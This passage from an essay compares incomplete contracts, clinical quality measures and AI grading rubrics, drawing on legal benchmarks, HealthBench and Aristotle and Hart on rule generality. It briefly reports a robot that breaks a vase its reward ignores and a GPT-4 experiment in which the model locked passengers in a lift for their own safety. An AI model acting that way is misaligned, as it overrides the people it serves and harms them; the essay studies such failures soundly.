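More careful lawyers could have fixed the pari passu clause, but some gaps in contracts would remain however careful the lawyers were. Economists call a contract complete if it states what each party must do and receive in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, review why real contracts fall short of this ideal. The parties cannot imagine every situation, and writing terms for all those they can imagine would cost too much. They may also leave a matter open on purpose because they expect to know more later. Finally, some things that matter to both parties are impossible to prove to a court.

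The last reason is central to the theory of incomplete contracts that Oliver Hart developed with Sanford Grossman and John Moore in the 1980s. The furniture shop and its supplier may both know that the supplier's staff have stopped trying, but the shop can't enforce a term requiring them to try if no outsider can tell whether they do. Since the contract can't settle such matters, it matters a great deal who has the right to decide what the contract leaves out. Under the theory, control of an asset should go to the party whose decisions, among those that can't be written into a contract, most affect the joint profit. If the shop's own ideas for the website matter more than the supplier's effort, the shop should own the code, so that the supplier can't use it to extract better terms later.

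Rubrics have a similar limit. Chen and colleagues require that independent judges be able to verify each criterion. This is sensible for a grading tool, but it excludes any quality that a client would recognise and a third party could not confirm.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's multitask model, published in 1991, shows why this can make things worse when people are paid by what others can verify. Suppose a lawyer divides the work on a contract between two tasks. One is putting in the clauses on a checklist, which the client can count. The other is fitting the terms to the client's business, which the client can't measure. If the lawyer spends $m$ hours on the measured task and $u$ on the unmeasured one, let the value to the client in pounds be

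$$V = 200\sqrt{m} + 200\sqrt{u}$$

Because of the square roots, each extra hour on a task adds less value than the one before. For a fixed fee, the lawyer is happy to work eight hours and divide them as the client would like. Working beyond eight hours is tiring and costs the lawyer the equivalent of $10(m+u-8)^2$ pounds. The best division of eight hours is four on each task, which is worth £800 to the client.

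The client now adds a bonus of £40 for each hour's worth of checklist work. An hour of fitting the terms is just as tiring but earns no bonus, so the lawyer stops doing it. The bonus also makes it worthwhile to work longer, up to ten hours, when $20(m-8) = 40$ and the tiredness from a little more work would cancel out the extra pay.

| | Fixed fee | Fixed fee plus bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on the checklist | 4 | 10 |
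| Hours fitting terms to the client | 4 | 0 |
| Value of the checklist work | £400 | £632 |
| Value of the fitted terms | £400 | £0 |
| Total value to the client | £800 | £632 |
| Bonus paid | £0 | £400 |

The lawyer works harder and does better on the checklist, but the client pays more for a worse contract. When two tasks compete for the same hours, rewarding one draws effort from the other. The switch is complete here only because the lawyer in the example doesn't care which task they spend time on. A lawyer with some professional pride would move fewer hours. The effect could even reverse if the tasks helped each other, for instance if working through the checklist prompted useful questions about the client's business.

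Holmström and Milgrom concluded that it can be better to offer a weaker reward for the measurable task. Their example was paying teachers a fixed salary rather than by their pupils' test scores, so that they don't neglect teaching creative problem-solving. In the model, a client does harm by paying according to the number of clauses, but not by merely counting them.

### The same gaps in an AI system's goals

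Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to AI. They treat a *reward function*, the rule that scores a system's behaviour during training, as a contract with the system, and argue that it will be incomplete for most of the same reasons as ordinary contracts. Designers can't foresee every situation and can't yet turn some goals into a reward. The paper calls errors in rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and recommends that designers plan for them.

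The multitask model also applies to AI design. A robot told to get coffee has at least two tasks, getting the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room, even though its designer thinks of them as one. Designers of a self-driving car can easily reward speed but can only roughly reward consideration for other drivers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the designers may have to reward speed less than they could, because otherwise the car will hardly respond to the weaker signal about consideration.

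Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though their contract doesn't mention vases either, because courts, custom and the fear of losing the job add an unwritten term to the contract. They conjecture that any robust solution for AI will also have to draw on norms from outside the reward function.

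They wrote this in 2018, before language models had learned from so much human writing. A current model could surely say that a worker shouldn't break the vase, so knowing the norm is less of an obstacle than it was. But a grader may not be allowed to use that knowledge. Peng and colleagues counted it as an error when an AI judge added requirements that a criterion didn't contain. Courts do something similar when they read an unwritten term into a contract, and people rely on them to do it. A judge that fills gaps will sometimes depart from the list, so a rubric's author has to decide whether to ask for gap-filling or for strict adherence to the criteria.

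### What tests of legal AI score

Many tests of AI on contracts measure whether a model can find a clause, which is easier to verify than whether the clause serves the client. *ContractEval* (2025) tested how well 19 models found clauses in 41 categories of legal risk. A model can do this perfectly by finding a liability cap without noticing that it is too low to protect the client. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes a system that reviews proposed changes to contracts. The paper reports that the system struggles to notice a larger budget or a later deadline, and that it ignores who the other party is.

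*AppSci-Bench* (2026) accounts for the client by pairing each of 50 contracts with one of four sets of company policies, such as "risk-averse" or "vendor-standard", which decide what rules apply. A clause that one company accepts could therefore violate another's policies. The largest part of the score depends on whether the AI system reports the expected violations. The test takes the choice of policies as given.

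Spotting a client's risks appears to be much harder than writing down what the parties have agreed. In tests of a model for Japanese law, *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) reports 0.83 for drafting contracts from a term sheet, a summary of the agreed points, but only 0.24 for reviewing a clause on a client's behalf. The drafting score comes from only six contracts and uses a different scale, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The review score is the share of expected points that the model raised, as judged by Claude Opus 5.5. Those points came from an official commentary, so a model would get no credit for finding a real risk that the commentary had missed.

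Narayanan and Singh tried to stop good drafting from hiding a serious defect. They had nearly 9,000 AI-written clauses scored on nine qualities, from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (dangerous), and gave each clause the worst of its nine scores. A clause with eight 1s and a 4 would average 1.3, but under their rule it gets a 4. By this standard, 23.9% of the clauses were ready to use and 22.9% were problematic or possibly unenforceable. Clauses for consumer contracts scored worst, often because they shifted too much risk onto the consumer. Three AI models scored the clauses, including one of the four that wrote them, and humans reviewed about a tenth of the clauses. All four writing models are small, so the results are weak evidence about the best current systems.

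Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, adopted an even stricter rule for its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. A task counts as done only if the work meets every criterion, which Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, call the all-pass standard. One task, about a change in a company's ownership, has 57 criteria. Clawdbytes (2026) quotes Harvey's reasoning that a report that identifies eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful", because a missing risk could change the economics of the deal. In June, Pinkston (2026), in *Harvey Expands Legal Agent Benchmark to Contract Negotiation*, reported that Harvey had added 500 tasks on drafting, reviewing and negotiating contracts.

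The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its own version and found at launch that the best model, Claude Fable 5, completed 14.2% of tasks, and the next best 7.5%. These scores are low partly because a model must meet every criterion to complete a task, which gets much harder as the list gets longer. If a model had a 95% chance of meeting each of 57 criteria, independently, it would meet all of them only 5% of the time. The judge's mistakes add up in the same way, so a judge that wrongly failed 2% of met criteria would reject a perfect report about two times in three. Vals AI, another testing firm, therefore also shows how many individual criteria each model meets.

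Artificial Analysis's current version of the test uses a panel of judges and gives no credit to work that contains any material fabrication. The best models now rarely fabricate, and GPT-6.2 Astra averages 0.03 cases per task. Even so, requiring work to pass every criterion protects a client only against the risks those criteria cover.

An AI judge can work without a list of criteria by judging what an answer leaves out. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) had a model split answers about contracts into single claims, mark each as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and add any important omissions. Its relevance scores, which include omissions, correlated at only 0.37 and 0.35 with lawyers' scores on two sets of questions, though this was better than the older methods they tried. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now long out of date, and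 a current model would probably do better. But identifying omissions is harder than checking a criterion someone has already written.

Few of these benchmarks come with strong evidence about their judges either. *SoK* (2026), a survey of automatic grading in law, finds that leading benchmarks have moved since 2025 to rubrics written or begun by experts and applied by AI judges. Several have no reported comparison with human graders, and one had its judge checked on only three scripts, all of which had passed.

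One task in *JudgmentBench* (2026) makes the client's interest explicit by asking for a more client-favourable version of an indemnity clause, which is a promise to cover another party's losses. It has six criteria for grading the result. Even then, a clause could favour the client so heavily that the other side would refuse to sign. The tests described here all score documents, and none measures what the client gains or loses when a contract is negotiated or disputed.

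### Whether the judge should look past the terms

One remedy would be to tell the AI judge to consider the client's interests directly and treat the list as a guide. Contract lawyers object that clear terms protect people from a judge's guess about what is good for them. The furniture shop may have accepted the £36,000 cap knowingly, because this supplier charges half as much as its rivals. If so, a judge that rejected the draft for the shop's own good would overrule a reasonable decision.

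Robert Scott, who co-wrote the pari passu study, and Alan Schwartz have made a version of this argument against the result in *Jacob and Youngs*. As Goldberg recounts it, they think builders should owe the full cost of fixing a defect, even when it is far more than the difference in value. A builder who has already been paid has less reason to take care if the penalty for a mistake is small, and in this case checking the pipe as it arrived would have cost almost nothing. They also argue that standards such as "good faith" are too vague for the parties to know how to behave, and give them an incentive to break terms to bargain for better ones.

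Goldberg replies that strict enforcement creates its own temptations. An owner who wants to avoid the last payment can search the house for any trivial departure from the specifications, and builders must spend money guarding against all of them. Goldberg also cites the building trade's standard contract, from the American Institute of Architects, which makes the builder pay for repairs. But if the owner decides to keep the defective work, the price falls by an "appropriate and equitable" amount. The parties have deliberately agreed to a vague standard for cases like Kent's, which is good evidence against the claim that they would always prefer a strict one.

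The pari passu case partly supports the objection, since a court's unexpected reading gave a result neither party wanted. It also shows the limits of relying on the written terms, because the drafters couldn't say what those terms meant. Holding people to their words makes most sense when they chose the words, understood them and could have changed them. Kent was a lawyer with an architect to advise him. But a shop owner who asks an AI system for a contract has probably never seen the checklist another AI system uses to grade it, so enforcing that checklist strictly does little to protect the owner's choices.

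The specifications for Kent's house sensibly made one brand of pipe the standard and let the builder propose another, as long as the architect approved the change in writing before the pipe went into the walls. An AI judge could likewise report that the shop's draft has all eight clauses, then ask the owner whether £36,000 would be enough if the website failed in December.

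## Clinical guidelines: following the recommendation and helping the patient

The criteria for good medical care mostly come from people who have never met the patient. A *clinical guideline* is a set of recommendations, usually about one disease, that an expert committee bases on research and its own judgment. Regulators and insurers turn some of these recommendations into *quality measures*, which score doctors and hospitals on how often eligible patients get the recommended care. Accredited American hospitals have had to report results on such measures since 2002, so medicine has long experience of grading work against written criteria.

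### From a trial to a pass mark

A recommendation usually starts with trials that compare patients who get a treatment with similar patients who don't. The result is an average for the people in the trial, who tend to be younger and healthier than the people doctors see.

Suppose a trial finds that a drug prevents heart attacks in 5 of every 100 people who take it for ten years, and causes serious bleeding in 1 of every 100, mostly in the first few months. That is a good drug for a healthy 60-year-old. But for frail patients who will probably live for two more years, it prevents a heart attack in only 5 × 2/10 = 1 of every 100, if the benefit builds up evenly. If frailty triples the risk of bleeding, the drug causes serious bleeding in 3 of every 100. The trial's result is correct, but it is a poor guide to treating these patients.

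The committee then decides how strong the evidence is and words its recommendation. It normally expects doctors to use their judgment and ask patients what they want. A quality measure leaves little room for either, because an auditor needs a list of patients who qualify and a yes-or-no question that their records can answer:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{eligible patients who received the treatment}}{\text{all eligible patients}}$$

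People measuring quality also tend to replace the question with one that is easier to answer. Birkmeyer, Kerr and Dimick (2006), in *Improving the Quality of Quality Measurement*, give the example of cholesterol. Controlling it in high-risk patients clearly prevents heart disease, but checking whether doctors have done so means reading medical records by hand, so insurers often just count cholesterol tests. Judging doctors by the test results can also mislead. In earlier research led by Kerr, 27% of patients appeared to be getting substandard care because their cholesterol was too high. When the researchers gave credit to doctors who had responded properly to a bad result, the figure fell to 13%.

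### Five diseases and twelve drugs

Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005), in *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, worked out what would happen if a doctor followed every relevant guideline at once. They chose nine chronic diseases that family doctors usually manage: high blood pressure, heart failure, angina, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), high cholesterol, diabetes, osteoarthritis, osteoporosis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which makes breathing difficult. For each disease, they used the latest evidence-based guideline from a major medical organisation. Two of the researchers independently read all nine guidelines. They disagreed on 22 of 117 judgments about the contents and resolved the disagreements by discussion.

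Seven of the guidelines discussed older people or people with other illnesses, but only four dealt with older people with several illnesses. Only the diabetes guideline considered whether a patient would live long enough to benefit from treatment. Seven mentioned patients' preferences, often with no advice on how to act on them. None discussed the burden of the whole treatment on patients or their carers. Many older people had several illnesses. In 1999, 48% of people aged 65 or over on Medicare, the American public insurance programme, had at least three chronic conditions.

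Boyd and colleagues then invented a 79-year-old woman with five of the diseases, all of moderate severity, and wrote her a treatment plan. Where a guideline left a choice, they picked generic drugs with the fewest doses and side effects.

| Disease | Drugs | Doses a day | Cost a month | A possible problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | hydrochlorothiazide, lisinopril | 2 | $38.98 | Hydrochlorothiazide can raise blood sugar, though probably not by much |
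| Diabetes | glyburide, metformin, aspirin, lovastatin | 5 | $140.19 | Aspirin with naproxen increases the risk of bleeding |
| Osteoarthritis | naproxen, omeprazole | 3 | $104.98 | Naproxen raises blood pressure and weakens hydrochlorothiazide |
| Osteoporosis | alendronate, calcium with vitamin D | 3, plus 1 a week | $70.32 | Calcium can reduce the amount of alendronate in the blood |
| COPD | ipratropium, albuterol | 6 | $51.98 | None known |
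| Total | 12 drugs | 19, plus 1 a week | $406.45 | |

She would take her medicines at five times between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m. The guidelines also gave her 14 other things to do, including several kinds of exercise and a diet complicated enough to need a dietitian. Some of the advice could conflict. For example, if diabetes had damaged the nerves in her feet, she might have to avoid the weight-bearing exercise that the osteoporosis guideline recommended.

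Each recommendation could be sound and the plan still harmful, because each committee mainly considered whether its own treatment was better than going without it. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose every drug does 3 units of good by itself, and every pair of drugs does an average of 0.6 units of harm through interactions, mistakes and inconvenience. The net benefit of $n$ drugs is then

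$$3n - 0.6 \times \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Six drugs make 15 pairs, so the patient gains 18 − 9 = 9 units. Twelve drugs make 66 pairs, so she loses 3.6 units. Real drugs are much less uniform. Many pairs do no harm, a few are dangerous, and some work better together. But the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of drugs, and a weighted sum of separate criteria includes an interaction only if somebody has written a criterion for it.

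Boyd and colleagues didn't show that real patients fare worse on such plans. Their patient was hypothetical, and they accept that another doctor might have written a somewhat different plan, though they expected it to be about as complicated. Their narrower claim, that these guidelines were a poor basis for judging the care of patients like her, is well supported. A doctor who sensibly left out some of the drugs could lose pay for it, and Boyd and colleagues feared that doctors would avoid such patients as "medical hot potatoes". Leaving the sickest patients out of the calculation would remove that problem, but also the reward for improving their care.

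### Antibiotics within four hours

The woman's case shows what could go wrong on paper, whereas the four-hour rule for pneumonia was a criterion that hospitals had to meet in practice. According to *A reality check for a widely used performance measure* in Today's Hospitalist, studies had linked a first dose of antibiotics within four hours to a 15% reduction in deaths over 30 days among patients who hadn't taken antibiotics before coming to hospital. In 2003 the Infectious Diseases Society of America's guideline recommended treatment within four hours, and insurers tied some of their payments to it.

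The deadline for giving antibiotics was counted from the patient's arrival, before anyone knew who had pneumonia. Heart failure and asthma can also cause breathlessness. Doctors might miss the deadline if they waited for a conclusive X-ray, but they could always meet it by giving antibiotics to everyone with a cough.

*Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) compared patients admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia before and after the guideline came out.

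| | January–June 2003 | January–June 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients admitted with a pneumonia diagnosis | 199 | 319 |
| Received antibiotics within four hours | 53.8% | 65.8% |
| No abnormality on the chest X-ray | 20.6% | 28.5% |
| Pneumonia was still the final diagnosis | 75.9% | 58.9% |

The share of patients treated on time rose by 12 percentage points, but the share who turned out to have pneumonia fell by 17. Patients also received more antibiotics on average, and the death rate did not change significantly.

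National data give a more reassuring picture. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009) examined 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms from 2001 to 2005. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10% of these visits before hospitals had to publish their scores and 11% afterwards, and gave antibiotics in 34% before and 35% afterwards. Hospitals with higher scores differed mainly in their shorter waiting times for all patients, which are a real improvement in care.

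The two results are compatible. The national survey couldn't show whether diagnoses were correct or which hospitals stood to gain financially from a high score. A hospital under financial pressure might well behave differently from one that only had to publish its results. But if false diagnoses had increased everywhere, the overall rate would have risen too, unless doctors had also begun to miss about as many real cases. *Accountability Measures* (Chassin, Loeb and colleagues, 2010) says the rule "undoubtedly" led to inappropriate antibiotics. That was probably true of some hospitals, but there is little evidence that it happened nationwide.

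The National Quality Forum, which endorses American quality measures, changed the rule anyway in April 2007. It replaced the four-hour limit with six hours and allowed hospitals to exclude some patients whose diagnosis was uncertain. The Infectious Diseases Society dropped the fixed limit and recommended only that patients get their first dose in the emergency department. Medicare needed a new annual rule to drop the four-hour measure, so hospitals kept reporting against it for about 20 months after it lost its endorsement. Poyer (2008), in *Change in Composition of the National Inpatient Hospital Quality Pneumonia Measure Set*, told Medicare's contractors that the measure would end with patients discharged in January 2009, and gave "unintended consequences" as one reason. Medicare's 2012 rule removed the six-hour version too, according to the Quality Reporting Center's *IQR Program Rule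 History*.

In 2008, Wachter and colleagues drew several lessons from the episode. One was to be very cautious about applying results from patients with a known diagnosis to patients without one. They also suggested that some measures should reward a range of performance instead of perfection, so that a doctor can take longer over a doubtful case. And they wanted the people who would have to use a measure to help design it, and for the measure to be reviewed regularly afterwards.

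Pneumonia is hard to diagnose even without a deadline. *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults* found that 12.0% of 17,290 patients treated for pneumonia in 48 Michigan hospitals had been wrongly diagnosed, with older people and people with dementia at the highest risk. Newer measures therefore count overtreatment. *Electronic Clinical Quality Measures of Antibiotic Use in Hospitalized Adults* (2026) describes two, one for courses that last more than five days without good reason and one for unnecessarily broad antibiotics. When checked against a review of patients' records at one hospital, both identified 96% of the cases they were meant to catch. This is good evidence that software can apply the measures accurately, but only research on patients can justify the five-day limit.

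### Counting a refusal as a failure

In 2002, auditors for the US Department of Veterans Affairs examined the records of 229 patients at its San Francisco hospital to see how many had been screened for colorectal cancer. The hospital's rate was 58%, against a national target of 65%, according to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2004). Louise Walter, a physician at the university, and three colleagues decided to check the audit itself.

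Many of the patients had illnesses such as advanced prostate cancer or kidney failure. Screening mostly helps people years later, while its risks, such as a perforated colon, are immediate. Walter thought the doctors who decided against screening these patients had given them good care. The auditors counted each of those decisions as a failure, along with each case where a patient refused the test.

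Walter, Davidowitz and colleagues (2004), in *Does VA Colorectal Cancer Screening Performance Measure Reflect Quality?*, give the compliance rate as 65%, so the two accounts disagree about whether the hospital missed its target. Of the 81 patients whom the auditors marked as failures, 43% had declined screening and 12% had missed their appointments. Of the patients who counted as successes, 39% had been tested to diagnose a problem, which isn't screening. The measure misclassified patients in both groups, and more careful auditors wouldn't have helped, since they would have followed the same definitions.

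A later example shows how a measure can leave out judgment that the guideline allows. American guidelines recommended screening people aged 50 to 75 and, for those aged 76 to 85, deciding based on the patient's health. The Veterans Affairs measure used only age. In a 2014 study that NEJM Journal Watch summarises, Saini and colleagues found that an unhealthy 75-year-old was 1.6 times as likely to be screened as a healthy 76-year-old, who had much more to gain.

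### When the guideline is right

Some of the omissions in San Francisco were unwise. About 36 of the 81 patients had neither refused screening nor missed an appointment. Some of them were too ill to benefit, but doctors may have overlooked others. Similarly, in the cholesterol research, 13% of patients still seemed to be getting substandard care after the researchers had credited their doctors for responding properly.

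Heart attack treatment provides better evidence. Chassin and colleagues report that American hospitals prescribed beta-blockers, which reduce the strain on the heart, to 87.3% of eligible patients at discharge in 2002 and 98.3% in 2009. If nearly all eligible patients could take the drug in 2009, most of the one in eight who went without it in 2002 probably had no good medical reason to do so. Better record-keeping could explain part of the rise, but probably not most of it.

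Birkmeyer and colleagues considered this a model measure because trials had clearly shown that beta-blockers reduced deaths after a heart attack. But REDUCE-AMI, a trial published in 2024, found no benefit for patients whose hearts still pumped normally, so a criterion that was right when written can need revising twenty years later.

Hospitals' performance rose from 81.8% to 95.4% between 2002 and 2009 across all the measures that Chassin and colleagues thought worth keeping. They believe this improvement saved thousands of lives. That is plausible, but almost every hospital took part, so there was no comparison group to show how much care would have improved anyway. Measuring some tasks may also improve others, unlike in the case of the lawyer with the checklist bonus, who neglected whatever the client couldn't count. Birkmeyer and colleagues cite a comparison in which Veterans Affairs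 patients got better care than a national sample, most clearly in the care the department measured but also in other care for the same conditions.

Chassin and colleagues propose four tests that a measure should pass before it is used to reward or punish hospitals. First, strong research must show that the treatment improves patients' health. Second, the measure must capture whether the hospital actually provided the treatment. Third, few other steps should have to go right before the patient benefits. Fourth, using the measure should have little or no chance of causing harm. They judged that 22 of 28 measures passed. The six-hour antibiotic limit failed the fourth test. A measure of whether heart failure patients got instructions on leaving hospital failed the second, because auditors could see only that a box had been ticked, and hospitals that scored well had no fewer readmissions. Physicians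 have since reviewed 86 Medicare measures for validity.

These tests would suit an AI rubric well. The second is roughly what researchers check when they compare an AI judge with people, and the other three concern the criteria.

### What physicians checked in HealthBench

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversation, uses criteria written by physicians instead of criteria taken from guidelines. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares its Chinese benchmark with HealthBench, the physicians wrote a median of 11 criteria for each conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points.

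Physicians wrote most of HealthBench's criteria to fit one particular conversation each, but 34 *consensus criteria* apply to many conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's questions to test the AI summaries in Google's search results. Of the 41,180 criteria it applied, 85% were each specific to one conversation, and about 30% described something an answer should avoid.

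HealthBench checked its AI grader against 60,896 verdicts from physicians on whether replies met the consensus criteria. GPT-4.1, the original grader, had a macro F1 of 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check on about a tenth of the data and got nearly the same score, 0.707.

The check covers only HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, and graders don't necessarily treat the rest in the same way. In tests for *MeditronFO*, Gemma-4-31B was stricter than GPT-4.1 on the consensus criteria but more lenient on criteria written for one conversation. The check also doesn't test whether each criterion is worth the right number of points. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) notes that physicians only had to answer "met" or "not met", so a physician could agree that a reply had met a 10-point criterion but think the criterion deserved 2 points.

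Even on that simple question, physicians often disagreed, and the reasons are mostly unknown. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* attributed little of the variation in their answers to differences in physicians' strictness or to particular criteria, and left 81.8% unexplained. Some of the unexplained variation must come from the individual cases, but no physician saw the same case twice, so we can't tell how much comes from physicians judging inconsistently.

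### Should every criterion have a source?

*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for having no formal link between its criteria and medical evidence. Physicians wrote and weighted each criterion without having to explain why it mattered more than another, so a reader can't tell whether an authoritative guideline would support a "correct" answer. *GAPS* instead generates criteria automatically from guidelines with GRADE, a widely used system for rating how certain medical evidence is.

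Physicians are still in charge in a newer benchmark, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), but they have to cite sources. Fourteen clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals linked every criterion containing a medical claim to at least one source. They also matched the wording to the strength of the evidence, so that "suggestive of" and "diagnostic of" lead to different criteria. This is a sensible approach that would catch a physician who was confident but out of date.

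It might not change many individual criteria, though. *Position* (2026), which argues that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compared the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a related test, with guidelines. Of the 985 criteria that concerned medicine, guidelines supported 881, or 89%. They contradicted 28, didn't cover 67, and reported a lack of evidence or agreement on the other 9. An AI model did most of the sorting, and after checking its work by hand, the researchers conservatively put the supported share at 86%. If that estimate is about right, most of the criteria physicians write already match guidelines.

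Boyd's patient is a harder test, because every drug in her plan has a guideline behind it. Suppose her joint pain is bearable, and she would rather stop taking naproxen. She might then no longer need omeprazole, which is there to protect her stomach from it. A rubric that gives one point for each drug in her guidelines would score the two plans like this:

| | All 12 drugs | Without naproxen and omeprazole |
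|---|---|---|
| Score | 12/12 = 1.0 | 10/12 = 0.83 |
| Doses a day | 19 | 16 |
| Cost a month | $406 | $301 |
| Extra bleeding risk from aspirin with naproxen | yes | no |

The plan she prefers is probably safer, but it gets the lower score. Every criterion in this rubric can be traced to a respected source, and the judge has made no mistakes.

Supporters of anchoring can fairly reply that a rubric need not be this crude. *GAPS* includes negative criteria, so it could penalise giving naproxen with aspirin. The Chinese clinicians recorded when each criterion applies, and could have limited the naproxen criterion to patients whose pain justified the risk. Guidelines have also improved since 2005. In 2016 Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence published one on patients with several conditions. It advises doctors to ask about the burden of treatment and consider stopping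 medicines that do little good, so a rubric could now cite a guideline to support leaving a drug out.

Such fixes have limits because trials will never cover most combinations of diseases. There are 3,003 ways to choose five diseases from a list of 15. Boyd and colleagues thought that guidelines for many combinations would be unwieldy and based on little evidence. If every criterion must have a source, the rubric will have the most criteria where there is the most research, which is usually on single diseases. It could also lose some of the 67 criteria that guidelines did not address. Some of those may be one physician's habit, but others may reflect experience that nobody has studied.

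It seems best to require a source for claims of fact, such as whether two drugs interact, but not for a patient's priorities. *Health-SCORE* (2026), which turns rubrics into rewards for training medical models, has general criteria of both kinds. One requires the answer to follow the latest guidelines, and another requires it to ask for missing information. For the 79-year-old, the second could lead the model to ask which symptoms bother her most and how many medicines she can manage.

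Hospitals find it hard to measure whether doctors ask such questions. Medicare's 2025 rule added an Age Friendly Hospital measure, under which hospitals attest to practices such as asking older patients about their goals. An attestation has the same weakness as the ticked box for discharge instructions. An AI system is easier to check, because the judge can read the whole conversation and see whether the system asked the question and whether the answer changed its advice.

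## Whether criteria can be completed in advance

Somebody could repair each of the rubrics described so far, by adding the deadline for the housing appeal, the exclusion of lost profits or the danger of taking naproxen with aspirin. A more careful author might have thought of these things beforehand. But there is an old argument that no author, however careful, could think of everything:

1. People write criteria before they have seen all the work they will judge by them.
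2. Some of the work they haven't seen will differ from what they expected in ways that matter.
3. A judge who applies only the text of the criteria will get some of that work wrong.
4. Therefore, no list that people write in advance is fully adequate.

Criteria are *adequate* to the degree that work meeting them serves the interests at stake and work failing them does not. The argument is far older than economics, though economists reached a similar conclusion about contracts.

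### Equity and open texture

Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (book V, chapter 10) that laws have to be general, but that on some matters no general statement is right in every case. The lawmaker therefore writes for the usual case, knowing that the law will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle blames neither the law nor the lawmaker for these errors, which he attributes to the variety of human affairs. His remedy is *equity*, which means correcting the law where its generality makes it fail, by deciding as the lawmaker would have if they had known about the case. He compares this to the soft lead rulers that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of a stone.

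The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known modern example, a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. Hart called this uncertainty *open texture* and, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), gave two reasons for it. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and so they can't have settled exactly what they want. A council that bans vehicles may be thinking of cars and of quiet. When a child arrives with an electric toy car, somebody has to decide how much quiet to give up for the child's pleasure, which the council never considered.

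Aristotle and Hart describe different failures. An ambulance is plainly a vehicle, so the rule gives a clear but wrong answer in an emergency. The rule gives no clear answer about the toy car. Several AI judges would probably disagree about the toy car, which would alert someone checking them to the problem, but they could all agree that the ambulance broke the rule.

Rule writers can remove some open texture in advance. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues borrowed two methods from law. They rewrote ambiguous rules, as a government agency might, and told AI models which method of interpretation to use. On 5,000 scenarios from real conversations with chatbots, both methods significantly increased agreement about whether a response followed the rules. But this mostly helps with unclear cases, such as whether a toy car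 counts as a vehicle under a rule that bans vehicles. If the rule lacks a needed exception for ambulances, a panel that reads "vehicle" the same way will turn them away more consistently.

### Do the unseen cases matter?

People write criteria before seeing all the work. Even the HealthBench physicians, who wrote most of their criteria for specific conversations, couldn't read every reply that a future model might give. But this alone doesn't make a list inadequate. A proof checker can check proofs that nobody has imagined, because a proof's validity depends only on whether each step follows. The argument that criteria can't be completed in advance works only where new cases can raise new considerations, as they can in appeal letters, contracts and medical advice.

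In those fields, some failures are almost certain if the rubric is used often enough. Suppose that one reply in 500 raises something important that the rubric's author never considered. The chance of meeting at least one such reply is 18% in 100 replies (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰) and over 99.99% in 5,000. The rubric is then not fully adequate, but it still covers 99.8% of replies. The argument's conclusion is true for most interesting tasks, but it is rather weak, since it doesn't show that a rubric is bad or that judging without one would be better. How much the rare failures matter depends on their consequences, and one missed appeal could lead to somebody losing their home.

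It takes a lot of reading to establish that failures are rare. If someone reads $n$ randomly chosen replies and finds no new kind of problem, the highest rate $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with this (at 95% confidence) is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

For 20 replies, $p$ is about 14%, so one reply in seven could still contain a problem that the author hasn't thought of. Lowering $p$ to 1% takes about 300 replies. Even then, the result applies only to replies like those in the sample, and a new model may fail in new ways.

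### Writing down the purpose

The argument also assumes that the judge applies only the text of the criteria. But the author could also state the purpose of the criteria and tell the judge to apply that. For the housing appeal, the purpose would be to help the woman get her benefit back. A judge who knew this would probably have noticed that waiting three weeks was terrible advice, even though no criterion mentioned Friday.

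This is a good objection, and it shows that a short list with a stated purpose can work better than a much longer list without one. But a purpose is also a general statement that somebody writes in advance. Suppose the doctor's note would strengthen the woman's appeal but reveal an illness that she wants to keep from the council. "Help her get her benefit back" favours sending the note, but as with Hart's toy car, nobody has settled the competing concern, in this case how much her privacy should count.

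A broad purpose can also justify too much. He and colleagues put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift and gave it Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. A passenger told GPT-4 that the city was locked down because of a deadly virus. When a couple then asked to go to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety.

The objection also depends on whether AI judges can weigh a purpose sensibly. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested this with short stories about rules, including Hart's rule about vehicles. In each story, people and models rated how far they agreed that a character had broken the rule. One restaurant forbids dogs so that noisy pets won't disturb its customers:

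| Who comes in | Against the wording | Against the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Vicky, with her noisy dog | yes | yes |
| Louis, who has a disability, with a well-behaved service dog | yes | no |
| Paula, with a squawking parrot | no | yes |
| Josh, with a friend | no | no |

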